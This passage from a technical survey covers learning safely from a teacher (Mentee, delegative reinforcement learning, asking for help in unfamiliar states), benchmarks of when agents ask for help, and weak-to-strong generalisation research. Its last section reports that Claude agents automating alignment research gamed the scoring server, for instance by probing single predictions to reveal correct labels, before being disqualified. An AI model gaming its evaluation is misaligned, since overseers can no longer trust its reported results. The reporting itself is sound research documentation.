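4. If the teacher acts, Mentee updates its beliefs about both the environment and the teacher. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest expected return according to its current beliefs, and updates only its beliefs about the environment.

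The probability in step 3 is

$$\beta = \sum_{m}\sum_{k=0}^{m-1}\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)}\,\min\Big\{1,\ \frac{\eta}{m}\,G_{m,k}\Big\}$$

where $G_{m,k}$ is the expected information gain from $m$ steps of teaching, as Mentee calculated it $k$ steps ago, and $\eta$ sets how eager it is to ask. (Terms that would reach back before the first step drop out.) The fractions in front of the minimum add up to exactly 1, so $\beta$ can never exceed 1. Mentee considers longer stretches of teaching because some facts take several steps to reveal, such as what lies at the end of a corridor. The terms with $k>0$ keep the probability up for the rest of a promising stretch, which gives the teacher a chance to finish it.

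Cohen and colleagues prove two results for Mentee. They assume that the agent's planning horizon is bounded, which ordinary discounting by $\gamma^t$ ensures. Theorem 3 is that requests for help die out:

$$\beta(h_{<t}) \to 0 \quad \text{with probability 1}$$

$\beta$ eventually stays below any fixed positive level, because Mentee would gain a fixed amount of information each time $\beta$ rose above that level, and its starting beliefs leave only a finite amount to gain.

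Theorem 4 is that Mentee does at least as well as its teacher in the limit:

$$\liminf_{t\to\infty}\Big[V^{\text{Mentee}}(h_{<t}) - V^{\text{teacher}}(h_{<t})\Big] \ge 0$$

Once Mentee can predict the teacher's behaviour, it can accurately predict what would happen if the teacher took over. It also learns to predict the results of its own actions, and would switch to the teacher's way if that looked better.

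Both theorems allow Mentee to surpass the teacher, but neither guarantees that it will. They also don't guarantee safety when Mentee acts alone. Its exploration is as safe as the teacher, but otherwise it acts on its own beliefs, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a poor generalisation could lead it into destruction. Theorem 4 would still hold after such an accident, because it compares Mentee with the teacher from Mentee's current position, and the teacher would do just as badly from inside a trap. Plaut and colleagues criticise guarantees of this type for that reason.

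Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee on a 10-by-10 grid. Some cells, at least five moves from the start, held dispensers that gave a reward of 1 three times in four. Others held traps that took away 30 points at every step from then on, so each step in a trap cancelled about 40 steps at a dispenser. The teacher knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. They compared Mentee with three agents from the literature that are optimal in the limit, and averaged the results over 20 runs.

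Mentee earned more than its teacher and the three other agents, which explored until they fell into traps. It handed control to the teacher on 6.7% of steps. The teacher kept Mentee away from the traps, and Mentee had learned to stay near dispensers, which the teacher ignored.

This setting favours Mentee because the teacher never made mistakes about traps and was otherwise easy to beat. Mentee also considered only teachers that choose at random from a fixed set of directions in each cell, and the real teacher was of that kind. Calculating over all computable environments is impossible in practice, so the program considered only what each cell might contain and planned approximately, looking six moves ahead.

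When the teacher can recognise a dangerous action as it comes up, Cohen and colleagues recommend the simpler approach of blocking it, as Saunders and colleagues did in the Atari games, because this disturbs the learner less. Mentee is for dangers that the teacher avoids but cannot recognise. For example, a pilot may never have flown a certain deadly sequence of manoeuvres, and might not see the danger if an autopilot began it.

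### A harmless teacher who sometimes gets it right

Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning gives a stronger guarantee in a much smaller setting, with finitely many states, actions and hypotheses. At each step the learner either acts itself or delegates the choice to the teacher. The teacher must be what Kosoy calls sane, meaning that it never takes an action that destroys long-term value, and that in every state it takes one of the best long-term actions with probability greater than some $\epsilon$.

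The learner uses the teacher's behaviour as a safety certificate. Because a sane teacher only takes safe actions, anything the teacher might do in a given state must be safe there. The algorithm proceeds in intervals:

1. The learner picks one hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs. A hypothesis specifies both how the world works and how the teacher behaves.
2. It follows the best policy for that hypothesis, with one check. If any hypothesis still under consideration implies that the teacher would never take the planned action in this state, the learner delegates.
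3. It updates its beliefs after every step and discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold.

Suppose the learner wants to open a valve, but one of its remaining hypotheses implies that a sane teacher would never do so. The learner lets the teacher act instead. If the teacher opens the valve, that hypothesis is ruled out, and the learner may open the valve itself from then on. Even if the teacher opens it only once in a hundred times, the learner can open it every time if it works out from its model of the world that this is the best choice.

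Kosoy proves that the learner's regret, measured from the start against the best possible policy, approaches zero as the discount factor $\gamma$ approaches 1, so the learner can surpass its teacher. This regret includes the full loss from falling into a trap. In a world without traps, even a teacher who acts at random is sane, so a teacher with no skill can be enough.

The regret, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, shrinks like $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$, while the number of delegations grows like $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$. Ignoring all other factors, a learner that plans over about 10,000 steps ($\gamma = 0.9999$) would have a regret of 0.1 and ask the teacher for help about 10 times. But the worst-case regret bound also contains a factor of $N^{1.5}$, where $N$ is the number of hypotheses. With 100 hypotheses that factor is 1,000, and the bound only falls to 0.1 when $1-\gamma$ is around $10^{-16}$. The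 result shows that such learning is possible in principle, but it is far from a usable method.

### Carrying advice over to similar situations

In a world with finitely many states, a learner could in the end ask about each of them. A real car or robot never meets exactly the same situation twice, so each piece of advice has to cover situations the teacher never saw. Plaut and colleagues make this possible with an assumption they call local generalisation. Let $\mu(s,a)$ be the probability of avoiding catastrophe when taking action $a$ in state $s$, and let $\pi^m$ be the teacher's policy. For any two states $s$ and $s'$,

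$$\big|\mu(s,\pi^m(s)) - \mu(s,\pi^m(s'))\big| \le L\,\lVert s-s'\rVert$$

where $\lVert s - s'\rVert$ is the distance between the states and $L$ is a constant. The left side is the change in safety if the learner uses, in $s$, the advice it received in $s'$. If the two states are close, old advice is nearly as good as new.

In their example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray normally carry a similar risk of cancer, so advice about one applies to the other. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, size would be the wrong measure of similarity, and the state would need a description that places the two spots far apart. The learner doesn't need to know that description or the constant $L$, but it must be able to tell how far the current state is from earlier ones.

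Similarity alone is not enough. In an earlier paper, *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove that in general a learner that asks for help on a vanishing share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even with a perfectly safe teacher. Their proof places situations at random points on a line and cuts the line into many short sections. In each section one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly risky, and learning which is safe in one section does not help the learner choose in the next.

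With a million steps, 10,000 sections, 1,000 questions and $L=1$, the learner knows the answer in at most a tenth of the sections. Elsewhere it guesses wrong about half the time, and each wrong guess carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000. It therefore makes about 450,000 wrong guesses and has roughly a 1 in 75,000 chance of surviving.

The positive results therefore also assume that the teacher's policy belongs to a known class of policies that a learner could master if no mistake were permanent. Formally, the class has a finite VC or Littlestone dimension, two measures of how many arbitrary patterns it can fit. With the VC dimension, the states must also not concentrate too heavily on a few points. Given these conditions, the 2025 algorithm does the following at each step:

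1. An ordinary learning algorithm predicts what the teacher would do in the present state.
2. The learner looks for the nearest state where it asked because the situation was unfamiliar and the teacher chose that same action. If it lies within a distance $\varepsilon$, the learner goes ahead.
3. If not, the learner asks, does what the teacher says, and remembers the answer.
4. Even in familiar territory, it occasionally asks at random, so that the prediction algorithm keeps improving.

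The prediction algorithm makes few mistakes because the teacher's policy is learnable. Each mistake reduces safety by at most $L\varepsilon$, because the learner acts alone only near a state where the teacher approved the same action. With a well-chosen $\varepsilon$, the total extra risk shrinks like $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$, ignoring other factors, where $n$ is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state.

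One wrong turn can cost the reward on all remaining steps, so the regret can be about $T$ times that risk. This gives their main result, Theorem 10, in which both the regret and the number of questions grow no faster than about

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}$$

The regret and the number of requests for help both grow sublinearly, so the learner's average performance approaches the teacher's while it asks less and less often. The regret compares the learner with a teacher who starts from the same place and acts separately throughout. A learner that ends up in Hell while its teacher reaches Heaven therefore has nearly the largest possible regret, which is not the case under Mentee's guarantee.

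The bound's usefulness depends heavily on the dimension $n$. At $T = 10^6$, ignoring constants, the regret for $n=1$ is $10^{4.5}$, or about 32,000, an average of 0.03 per step when rewards lie between 0 and 1. For $n=10$ the exponent is 21/22 and the average is 0.53, so under the bound the learner could lose about half of the maximum possible reward and ask for help on about half of all steps. Reducing the average to 0.03 with ten dimensions would take $10^{33}$ steps. Even the figure for one dimension is optimistic, because the full bound also contains a factor of $\log T$, which is about 14 here.

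The number of questions needed to cover a space grows rapidly with its number of dimensions. With points spaced 0.1 apart, a line of length 1 takes about ten questions, while a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 takes about ten billion. Plaut and colleagues suggest starting the learner with a set of recorded examples, so that it would not need to cover the whole space by asking. They acknowledge that their algorithm needs a perfect measure of distance between states, and that reliably detecting unfamiliar situations is still a major open problem.

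The three approaches compare as follows:

| | Mentee | Delegative reinforcement learning | Asking in unfamiliar states |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | Any computable environment | Finitely many states and hypotheses | Infinitely many states, with advice that carries over between similar ones |
| Teacher | Any policy on the learner's list, but safe exploration needs a safe teacher | Never makes an irreversible mistake and sometimes takes the best action | Any policy from a known, learnable class |
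| Guarantee | At least the teacher's value in the limit, from the learner's current position | Close to the best possible return, from the start | Close to the teacher's return, from the start |
| Surpassing the teacher | Possible | Guaranteed over a long enough horizon if the teacher is not already optimal | Not a goal, since the learner never uses rewards |

The last row fits the pattern of the earlier sections, in which a learner needs a source of information about the goal besides the teacher's choices. In delegative reinforcement learning, the learner has such a source because it knows the reward of every state. In the third approach, the learner only sees what the teacher would do, so if the teacher is dangerous, the learner will be too. The 2024 paper recommends using a teacher who is almost always safe, and suggests that if none exists, it may be better to avoid the application.

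### When nobody is there to ask

Asking for help requires someone to answer, and a company that runs a million agents can hardly give each one a supervisor. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies a learner that can only choose between following an existing policy and doing nothing. Doing nothing always earns 0. Acting earns at most 1 but can lose any amount, and the policy works well in familiar situations but unpredictably elsewhere.

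Caution is provably necessary. If situations can be unfamiliar enough (if their average distance from familiar ones is infinite), an algorithm that always acts on the first step, whatever it sees, can have infinite expected regret. Most standard algorithms begin by trying every option at least once.

They also prove that no algorithm, however cautious, can guarantee sublinear regret if every situation is very unfamiliar. As in Heaven or Hell, acting might give a reward of 1 each time or might be ruinous, and doing nothing gives no information about which.

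Between these extremes, their algorithm acts only within a trusted region around the familiar cases, and stops acting wherever the results so far prove that acting is harmful. It achieves sublinear regret when situations come from a fixed distribution. Like the results with a teacher, the regret bound gets much worse with more dimensions. The learner can learn from harmful mistakes that aren't fatal, but it also needs a safe way to do nothing. A warehouse robot usually has one because it can stop, which isn't safe for a car in the fast lane of a motorway.

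### Knowing when to ask

All of these proofs assume the learner has an accurate sense of what it doesn't know, whether from well-founded beliefs or from a perfect measure of distance. Experiments show that this is hard to obtain. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) introduces YRC-Bench, where YRC stands for yielding and requesting control. A learner that has mastered its training tasks moves to changed versions of them, such as larger mazes or harder game levels. A teacher who is good at the changed tasks can take over, but each step of help reduces the reward. The learner has to decide at every step who acts, and it has not interacted with the teacher during training.

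The benchmark covers 19 environments, of which 11 are Procgen games, 3 are grid mazes and 5 are simulated robot tasks. The researchers compared 23 methods and trained or evaluated more than 2,600 policies. Some methods asked when the learner's own network was unsure of its action. Others used a detector for unfamiliar inputs, and the simplest asked at random with a fixed probability. (Disagreement among several networks is another possible alarm.)

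Even the most successful methods came first in only 3 of the 19 environments. Asking for help at random, with a well-chosen probability, was among the best. The methods based on the network's uncertainty did significantly better than the detector for unfamiliar inputs in 10 environments. This fits poorly with the theory, in which the agent decides whether to ask based entirely on whether an input is unfamiliar. One explanation is that the agent does not always need help with an unfamiliar input. For example, a new background colour in a game doesn't change the right move.

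Danesh and colleagues also trained a reference policy with access to the teacher and the test tasks, which a real learner would not have. The way it generated candidate policies led to substantial gains in 10 environments, so it was possible to make much better decisions about when to ask for help. In 15 environments, the reference policy did better when it saw the raw observations than when it saw only the learner's internal signals. They conclude that a network trained only to act alone does not acquire helpful information about its own uncertainty that is easy to extract.

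In YRC-Bench, the teachers are programs, each request for help carries a fixed penalty, and every episode starts afresh. The benchmark therefore measures whether asking is worth the penalty more than whether it prevents permanent harm.

Language model agents also have trouble asking for help. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) took 300 programming and database tasks and removed or blurred three to five pieces of information in each. For example, a task might be to count the "quick" pit stops, with no definition of "quick". Agents could ask a simulated colleague questions, but the colleague answered only those about missing or unclear information. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent solved, given three attempts.

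| Model | Database, full information | Database, must ask | Programming, full information | Programming, must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0 | 5.3 | 67.3 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 17.3 | 67.3 | 1.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7 | 35.3 | 84.7 | 5.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7 | 39.3 | 69.1 | 9.4 |

The fall exaggerates how bad the agents are at noticing gaps, because an agent had to close every gap to pass. An agent that notices each of four gaps 60% of the time finds all four in only 13% of tasks. Still, no model asked about more than 61% of the gaps in the database tasks or 36% in the programming tasks. These models date from early 2026, and newer ones may be better at asking.

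The agents mostly failed to realise that they were guessing. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 only the written database task, with no tools to explore the data, the share of gaps it asked about fell from 61% to 11%. Many gaps only show up once the work has begun, so an agent that asks all its questions at the start will miss them. Trinh and colleagues also trained a 32-billion-parameter model by rewarding it for asking about real gaps and penalising irrelevant questions. The model got better at asking and solved more tasks, and the gains transferred between programming and database work. This suggests that asking is a general skill rather than a separate habit for each kind of task.

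An agent that runs a wrong database query can usually correct it and run it again. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tests whether models become more careful when an action can't be undone. In each of its 156 short scenarios, a model may act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact, or refuse. Some scenarios come in pairs that differ in one respect. In one pair, a user asks an agent to clean up generated files, and the proposed action is either to move a file to the trash, where the user can restore it for 30 days, or to delete it permanently.

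All ten models acted less often when the action was irreversible, by between 17 and 63 percentage points. Pochampally warns against reading much into the exact figures, since many of the pairs also differ in some other way, and the scenarios for each feature come from only three families. The models also acted in 20% to 59% of the cases where most human annotators would have stopped, although the annotators often disagreed with each other.

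The models were less cautious when they had to do the work themselves. Pochampally first showed each model a proposed action and asked what it would do, then gave it the same situation as a task with simulated tools. Every model paused to ask less often when doing the task, and for one model the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. A developer who tests an agent only by questioning it could badly overestimate how often it will ask.

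Written rules help models decide when to ask for approval. In separate tests, three of the models applied an explicit policy about what needed approval with at least 97% accuracy. For irreversible actions that a developer can list beforehand, such as permanent deletion, a plain instruction to ask first is likely to work much better than relying on the model to recognize the danger, though it won't cover dangers the developer didn't foresee.

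## Strong language models trained by weaker ones

Asking a teacher for help is only useful if the teacher knows the answer. People who supervise a language model more capable than they are will sometimes be wrong, and many tasks have no game result or success signal to correct their mistakes.

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) proposed studying this with tasks whose answers the researchers know, as in sandwiching. A small language model stands in for the human teacher and a much larger one for the superhuman learner.

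### The 2023 experiment

The researchers, who worked at OpenAI, took each task through three steps:

1. They trained a small model on half of a dataset, using the correct answers. This model became the teacher and labelled the other half, making mistakes.
2. They trained a much larger model on the teacher's labels. The larger model had already learned from huge amounts of text in pretraining, but nobody had trained it for this task.
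3. They trained another copy of the larger model on the correct answers. Its score represents the learner's full ability at the task.

When the learner ends up better than its teacher, they call the result weak-to-strong generalisation. They measure it by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{learner's score} - \text{teacher's score}}{\text{full ability} - \text{teacher's score}}$$

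If the teacher scores 60%, the learner 74% and the copy trained on correct answers 80%, the learner has recovered 14 of the 20 points in the gap, so its PGR is 0.7. A learner that only matches its teacher has a PGR of 0, and one that does worse has a negative PGR. Because PGR is a share, it doesn't show how large the gap was. With a two-point gap, a PGR of 0.7 means a gain of 1.4 points.

All the models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest had about ten million times the pretraining compute of the smallest. They had three kinds of task: answering yes-or-no questions that the researchers made from 22 language datasets, on subjects from ethics to film reviews; finding the best first move in chess puzzles; and, in reward modelling, predicting which of two ChatGPT answers a person had preferred.

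| Task | PGR from plain training on the labels | What raised it |
|---|---|---|
| Language datasets | Above 0.2 even with very weak teachers, often above 0.5 for the largest learners | Rewarding the learner's own confident answers, which took the widest gap from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 |
| Chess puzzles | Close to 0 with the smallest teachers, above 0.4 when the gap was small | Passing labels up through models of intermediate size |
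| Reward modelling | About 0.1, and almost never above 0.2 | First training the learner to predict the text of the conversations, which added 0.1 to 0.2 |

The learner beat its teacher in nearly every pairing, but the results were worst for reward modelling, the task closest to how companies train chat assistants. Burns and colleagues concluded that training on human preferences will probably scale poorly to superhuman models unless someone improves the method.

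A learner can also have a positive PGR even if training made it worse, because PGR measures progress from the teacher's level and doesn't account for what the learner could do beforehand. In chess, some learners with much weaker teachers played worse than the same model without extra training.

The method that worked best on the language datasets changes what the learner trains towards. Instead of the teacher's label alone, the target is a mixture:

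$$(1-\alpha)\, f_{\text{teacher}}(x) + \alpha\, \hat f_{\text{learner}}(x)$$

Here $f_{\text{teacher}}(x)$ is the probability the teacher gives to "yes" on question $x$, and $\hat f_{\text{learner}}(x)$ is the learner's current answer, rounded to 0 or 1. The weight $\alpha$ rises to 0.75 early in training for the largest learners. Suppose the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the learner leans towards "yes". The target is then 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so the learner becomes more confident in "yes" even though the teacher rates "no" as more likely.

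This helps only if the learner is usually right when it disagrees with its teacher. When the gap between the models was small, the method did slightly worse than plain training. The rounding also relies on half of the answers in these datasets being "yes", a proportion that a developer would otherwise have to estimate.

Bootstrapping replaces one large jump in ability between teacher and student with several small ones. The small model labels data for a somewhat larger one, which then labels new data for the next. Bootstrapping was the method that helped most in chess, but it brought only small gains on the language datasets and none in reward modelling.

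### Skills the learner already has

Training rewards the learner only for agreeing with the teacher's labels, so it isn't obvious why the learner would surpass the teacher. With unlimited data, a learner that fitted the labels perfectly would reproduce all of the teacher's mistakes and have a PGR of 0.

Burns and colleagues suggest that the learner acquired the skill in pretraining, so the labels don't have to teach it. For example, a small model might sort film reviews into favourable and unfavourable and get one in five wrong. A model pretrained on millions of reviews can already tell the two kinds apart, so the labels mainly indicate which distinction to make.

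Two of their results support this. First, on seven of the language tasks, showing the largest models five solved examples often worked about as well as training them on thousands of correct answers. Second, training a model on the teacher's flawed labels made the correct answer easier to read off its internal activity. A linear classifier trained on that activity with correct answers scored 72% on average, and 78% if the model had first been trained on the teacher's labels. When the whole model was trained on correct answers, it scored 82%.

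Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) analyse this mathematically in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. In their model, learning the task means finding the right direction $v_*$ in a space with a very large number $d$ of dimensions. A random direction is almost perpendicular to $v_*$, with an overlap of only about 0.01 when $d$ is 10,000. A learner that starts from a random direction can't find $v_*$ even with correct labels, because the noise in individual examples overwhelms the signal. Pretraining supplies a better starting direction, the one along which the data vary most.

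If that start is close enough to $v_*$, the learner's direction $w_T$ after $T$ examples satisfies, apart from a term that vanishes as $d$ grows,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|w_T - v_*\|^2 \;\le\; c_T\,(2-2\tau) + (1-c_T)\left(\frac{7\delta G}{\mu} + \frac{2\phi^2}{\mu^2}\right), \qquad c_T = \Big(1-\frac{\delta\mu}{d}\Big)^{T}$$

Here $\tau$ is the overlap the learner needs at the start, $\delta$ is the size of its training steps, and $G$ is the noise in single examples. The strength of training's pull towards the right direction is $\mu$, and $\phi$ limits how far the teacher's errors can bend that pull. As $T$ grows, $c_T$ shrinks, so the starting point matters less and the bracket matters more. Smaller steps reduce the first part of the bracket but slow learning. The second part comes from the teacher, and the learner can't reduce it. If $\phi$ is 0.3 of $\mu$, the second part is 2 × 0.09 = 0.18,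 and a teacher with half the bias would reduce it to 0.045.

The bound limits the learner's distance from the truth but doesn't include the teacher's distance, so it doesn't by itself prove that the learner surpasses the teacher. In simulations, learners that started with an overlap of at least 0.7 quickly passed the teacher, and learners that started at 0.1 never did. With prolonged training, the successful learners slowly drifted back towards the teacher's level of error, as one would expect given that a learner in this model can represent its teacher exactly.

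Yao and colleagues also tested real language models, using 154 snapshots from the pretraining of Pythia-6.9B and 317 from that of OLMo-7B. They trained each snapshot on labels for whether answers were helpful or harmless, produced by a model with about a billion parameters. Roughly the first 15 Pythia snapshots did not beat this teacher. Later ones did increasingly well, until their scores levelled off and began to fluctuate.

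How well a linear classifier could read the concept from a snapshot closely predicted the outcome, explaining about 90% of the variation for Pythia on harmlessness. This correlation is less impressive than it looks because the researchers froze each snapshot and trained only a linear layer on top, so a snapshot whose features suit linear classifiers was bound to do well.

In *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Awano and Suzuki (2026) assume that pretraining has given the learner partial information about the feature it needs. In their simulation, this information narrowed the feature to a particular 128 of 1,024 dimensions but did not specify its direction. When the learner trained on a weak teacher's labels for examples drawn mostly from those dimensions, the relevant neurons reached an overlap of about 0.95 with the correct direction within 10,000 steps. Ordinary training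 on examples from all 1,024 dimensions had not reached that overlap after 20 million steps, and it had overwritten many of the neurons used for another skill.

Their theorem has a similar limit. It guarantees only that the learner's error on the taught skill will be no higher than roughly the teacher's. In this theory, the learner therefore surpasses its teacher mainly by keeping skills the teacher never had, which is a weaker result than the OpenAI experiment measured.

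### Too little data to copy the mistakes

A learner may also surpass its teacher because it sees too few labels to copy the teacher's errors. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, show that this can happen even when learner and teacher are equally capable. In their analysis, both are linear models with $p$ parameters. The teacher learns from noisy measurements, and the learner sees only the teacher's predictions on $m$ new examples.

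If $p$ is 1,000, 1,000 predictions determine every parameter, and the learner becomes an exact copy of its teacher. With 300 predictions, the learner picks up only the part of the teacher that those predictions reveal. When most of the variation in the data lies along a few directions, that part can contain a lot of the signal and little of the noise. Zeinalpour and Najafi calculate which values of $m$, the number of predictions, let the learner outperform its teacher. The learner misses too much of the signal when $m$ is too small and copies too much of the teacher's noise when $m$ is too large. Depending on the noise and the data, the values that work can form one range or two separate ones.

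When the learner is larger than the teacher, how much of the teacher's error it learns depends on whichever is scarcer, the teacher's labels or the learner's size. A developer can safely increase the other. Zeinalpour and Najafi point to a 2025 study of language models in which adding more teacher-labelled examples eventually eliminated the learner's advantage, even though it still had much more capacity than the teacher.

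Burns and colleagues saw a similar pattern in reward modelling and on the language datasets. Large learners got better at the true task, then began to get worse well before finishing one pass through the training data. On the language datasets, stopping at the best moment would have given a PGR about 0.15 higher than training to the end, but finding that moment requires knowing the correct answers. Stopping when the learner agreed best with its teacher's labels gave a PGR about 0.10 lower than stopping at the best moment.

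Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Strong Model?*, find a related effect in linear learners. A linear learner quickly learns the directions in which the data vary a lot and hardly moves along the others, so it filters out much of the noise from the teacher's own training. It has no similar way to remove a bias that the teacher would have kept even with unlimited data, so it ends up close to a less noisy version of the teacher.

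### Mistakes the learner can't reproduce

The third explanation is that some of the teacher's mistakes may be hard for the learner to represent. Training would then bring the learner as close to the teacher as it can get, and the remaining disagreement would consist largely of mistakes it failed to copy. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, the learner outperforms its teacher by at least the amount by which the two disagree.

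For squared error, the argument is a matter of geometry. Treat every possible set of answers as a point in space. The answers the learner is able to give form a region, the truth $f^*$ lies inside it, and the teacher lies outside. Training moves the learner to the point of the region nearest to the teacher. If the region contains the straight line between any two of its points, the angle at the learner between teacher and truth is at least 90 degrees, since otherwise a small step towards the truth would also bring the learner closer to the teacher. Pythagoras's theorem then gives

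$$\|f_{\text{teacher}} - f^*\|^2 \;\ge\; \|f_{\text{learner}} - f^*\|^2 + \|f_{\text{learner}} - f_{\text{teacher}}\|^2$$

If the teacher's squared error is 10 and the squared disagreement is 4, the learner's squared error is at most 6.

This is attractive because anyone can measure the disagreement without knowing the correct answers. But checking whether the truth lies inside the learner's region requires those answers. A confused learner also disagrees with its teacher, so disagreement alone doesn't show that the learner has improved. If the learner can reproduce the teacher exactly, the disagreement and the guaranteed gain are both zero.

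Burns and colleagues created several sets of labels with the same overall error rate but different types of mistakes, and the learner's results varied widely between them. When they flipped labels at random, the learner ended up far more accurate than its labels, just as copying averages out a demonstrator's random mistakes. When they built the teacher from a subset of the learner's own features, so that the learner could imitate it perfectly, the learner hardly improved on it.

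They then made imitation as easy as possible by adding a sentence to every question that stated the teacher's verdict. The average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002, and the PGR of the method that rewards the learner's own confidence fell from about 0.8 to 0.046. Weak-to-strong generalisation therefore depends heavily on the teacher's mistakes being hard for the learner to copy.

In the original experiments, larger learners copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes than smaller ones. A shortage of capacity doesn't easily explain this, since a larger model can store more mistakes. The result makes more sense if the larger model already tended toward the right answer and saw too few labels to change that. The three explanations can all be true together, and Yao and colleagues' results combine at least two of them, because pretraining gives the learner an initial advantage and prolonged training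 on the teacher's labels removes some of it.

### Trust functions

If the teacher's mistakes set the ceiling, an obvious remedy is to discard the labels that are most likely to be wrong. Going by the teacher's stated confidence is unreliable, because weak models are often confidently wrong. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, use the teacher's internal activity instead:

1. The teacher answers questions from a dataset that has an answer key.
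2. A small network, the trust function, receives the teacher's internal activations at the end of each answer and learns to predict whether the answer is right.
3. The teacher answers new questions that have no key, and the trust function scores every answer.
4. The learner trains only on the answers with the highest scores.

On science and common-sense questions, a teacher model with 0.6 billion parameters scored 52.6%, but 98% of its answers that passed the filter were right. A learner with 14 billion parameters scored 87.1% after training on those answers, compared with 86.0% with unfiltered labels and 87.0% with correct labels.

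The difference between filtered and unfiltered labels is small partly because the learner was already good before this training. It scored 79.4% with no extra training, which would count as a PGR of 0.78. Uzunoğlu and colleagues therefore measure progress from the untrained learner instead of from the teacher. By that stricter measure, unfiltered labels gave 87% of the improvement that correct labels gave, and filtered labels gave 101%. Across eight pairings of teacher and learner on these questions, filtered labels did about as well as correct ones in five, better in one and worse in two.

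They then combined the filter with bootstrapping in chess. Each learner became the teacher of the next larger one, with a new round of filtering each time. The table shows the percentage of puzzles for which learners of three sizes found the right move. The first teacher, with 0.6 billion parameters, found it for only 6.9%.

| Training labels | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
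| Smallest teacher, unfiltered | 27.0 | 33.7 | 38.1 |
| Smallest teacher, filtered | 35.4 | 38.0 | 44.1 |
| Chain of teachers, unfiltered | 30.1 | 34.2 | 39.1 |
| Chain of teachers, filtered | 36.9 | 40.1 | 48.2 |
| Correct answers | 36.2 | 37.0 | 40.0 |

The largest learner in the filtered chain beat the one trained on correct answers by eight points. A further test suggests that most of this gain came from which puzzles the learner saw, not from the teacher's labels being better than the correct answers. When the researchers kept the puzzles that the filter had selected but replaced the teacher's moves with the official solutions, the 14-billion-parameter learner scored 43.6%, almost the same as the 44.1% with the teacher's moves. The filter preferred easier puzzles, but ease alone doesn't explain the gain, because giving large learners randomly chosen puzzles of the same difficulty didn't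 help. A small part of the gain came from puzzles where the teacher's move was at least as strong as the official one. "Full ability" in the PGR formula is therefore limited by the training set, and a method can exceed it by choosing better examples.

With models from another family, OLMo2, a much larger gap remained between learners trained on filtered labels and those trained on correct ones. A learner with 13 billion parameters scored 41.5% in chess with filtered labels and 54.5% with correct ones. Its teacher scored 28.5%, so the PGR was 0.5.

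The method also needs an answer key for related questions. A trust function trained on one set of multiple-choice questions worked on other sets, and one trained on ordinary mathematics problems worked on olympiad problems. Trust functions did badly when the kind of task changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess. In the chess experiments, the trust function was trained on labelled puzzles from the same source as the puzzles it then filtered.

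### Automated researchers

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) describes an attempt to have AI agents invent the training methods. The teacher was a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, and the learner was one with 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chat answers people preferred, the type of task on which OpenAI had recovered the least.

Two of the company's researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then started from there. Each had its own workspace, access to a forum for sharing results, and a server that returned the PGR of any predictions the agent submitted. After five more days and 800 combined hours of work, costing about $18,000, they reached 0.97. Giving each agent a different, vaguely worded starting idea helped a lot. Without that, the agents soon settled on similar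 ideas, though they still ended at almost three times the human result.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical report on the project, describe some of the methods. Many combine the teacher's labels with the learner's own untrained opinion. In one of them, which reached 0.78, a statistical model estimates how often the teacher is wrong on questions of each type and then applies Bayes' rule. Suppose the learner thinks answer A is better with probability 0.8, the teacher prefers B, and the teacher is wrong on 40% of similar questions. The probability that A is better is then

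$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.4}{0.8 \times 0.4 + 0.2 \times 0.6} \approx 0.73$$

so the method trains the learner towards A, against the teacher's label. This relies on the learner having a useful opinion before training starts, in line with the view that weak labels bring out skills from pretraining.

The agents also looked for ways to cheat. In a mathematics task, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, and had the learner pick it without using the teacher. In a coding task, an agent ran the programs to see whether they worked. Agents also changed single predictions and saw how the PGR changed, which revealed the correct labels for the questions they were least sure of. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified these entries. But because the agents could submit as often as they liked, even methods that didn't cheat had many chances to fit the particular test questions,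 so the PGR would probably be lower than 0.97 on new ones.

Results on other tasks are a better guide. The best method reached 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which Anthropic describes as double the human baseline. The second method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made coding results worse, where the untrained learner's predictions were much less accurate. The agents hadn't used either dataset to develop these methods, though the researchers adjusted settings for the new tasks.

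Anthropic also tried an agent-designed method on Claude Sonnet 4, a far larger model, with its own production training system. The gain was half a point, which is within the noise. The company's post calls this the agents' most effective method, but the technical report identifies it as the Bayesian method that had reached 0.78. Wen and colleagues attribute the failure to the untrained model's weak preferences on the company's data, which were not enough to correct the labels. They suspect that a better way of eliciting those preferences would have helped.

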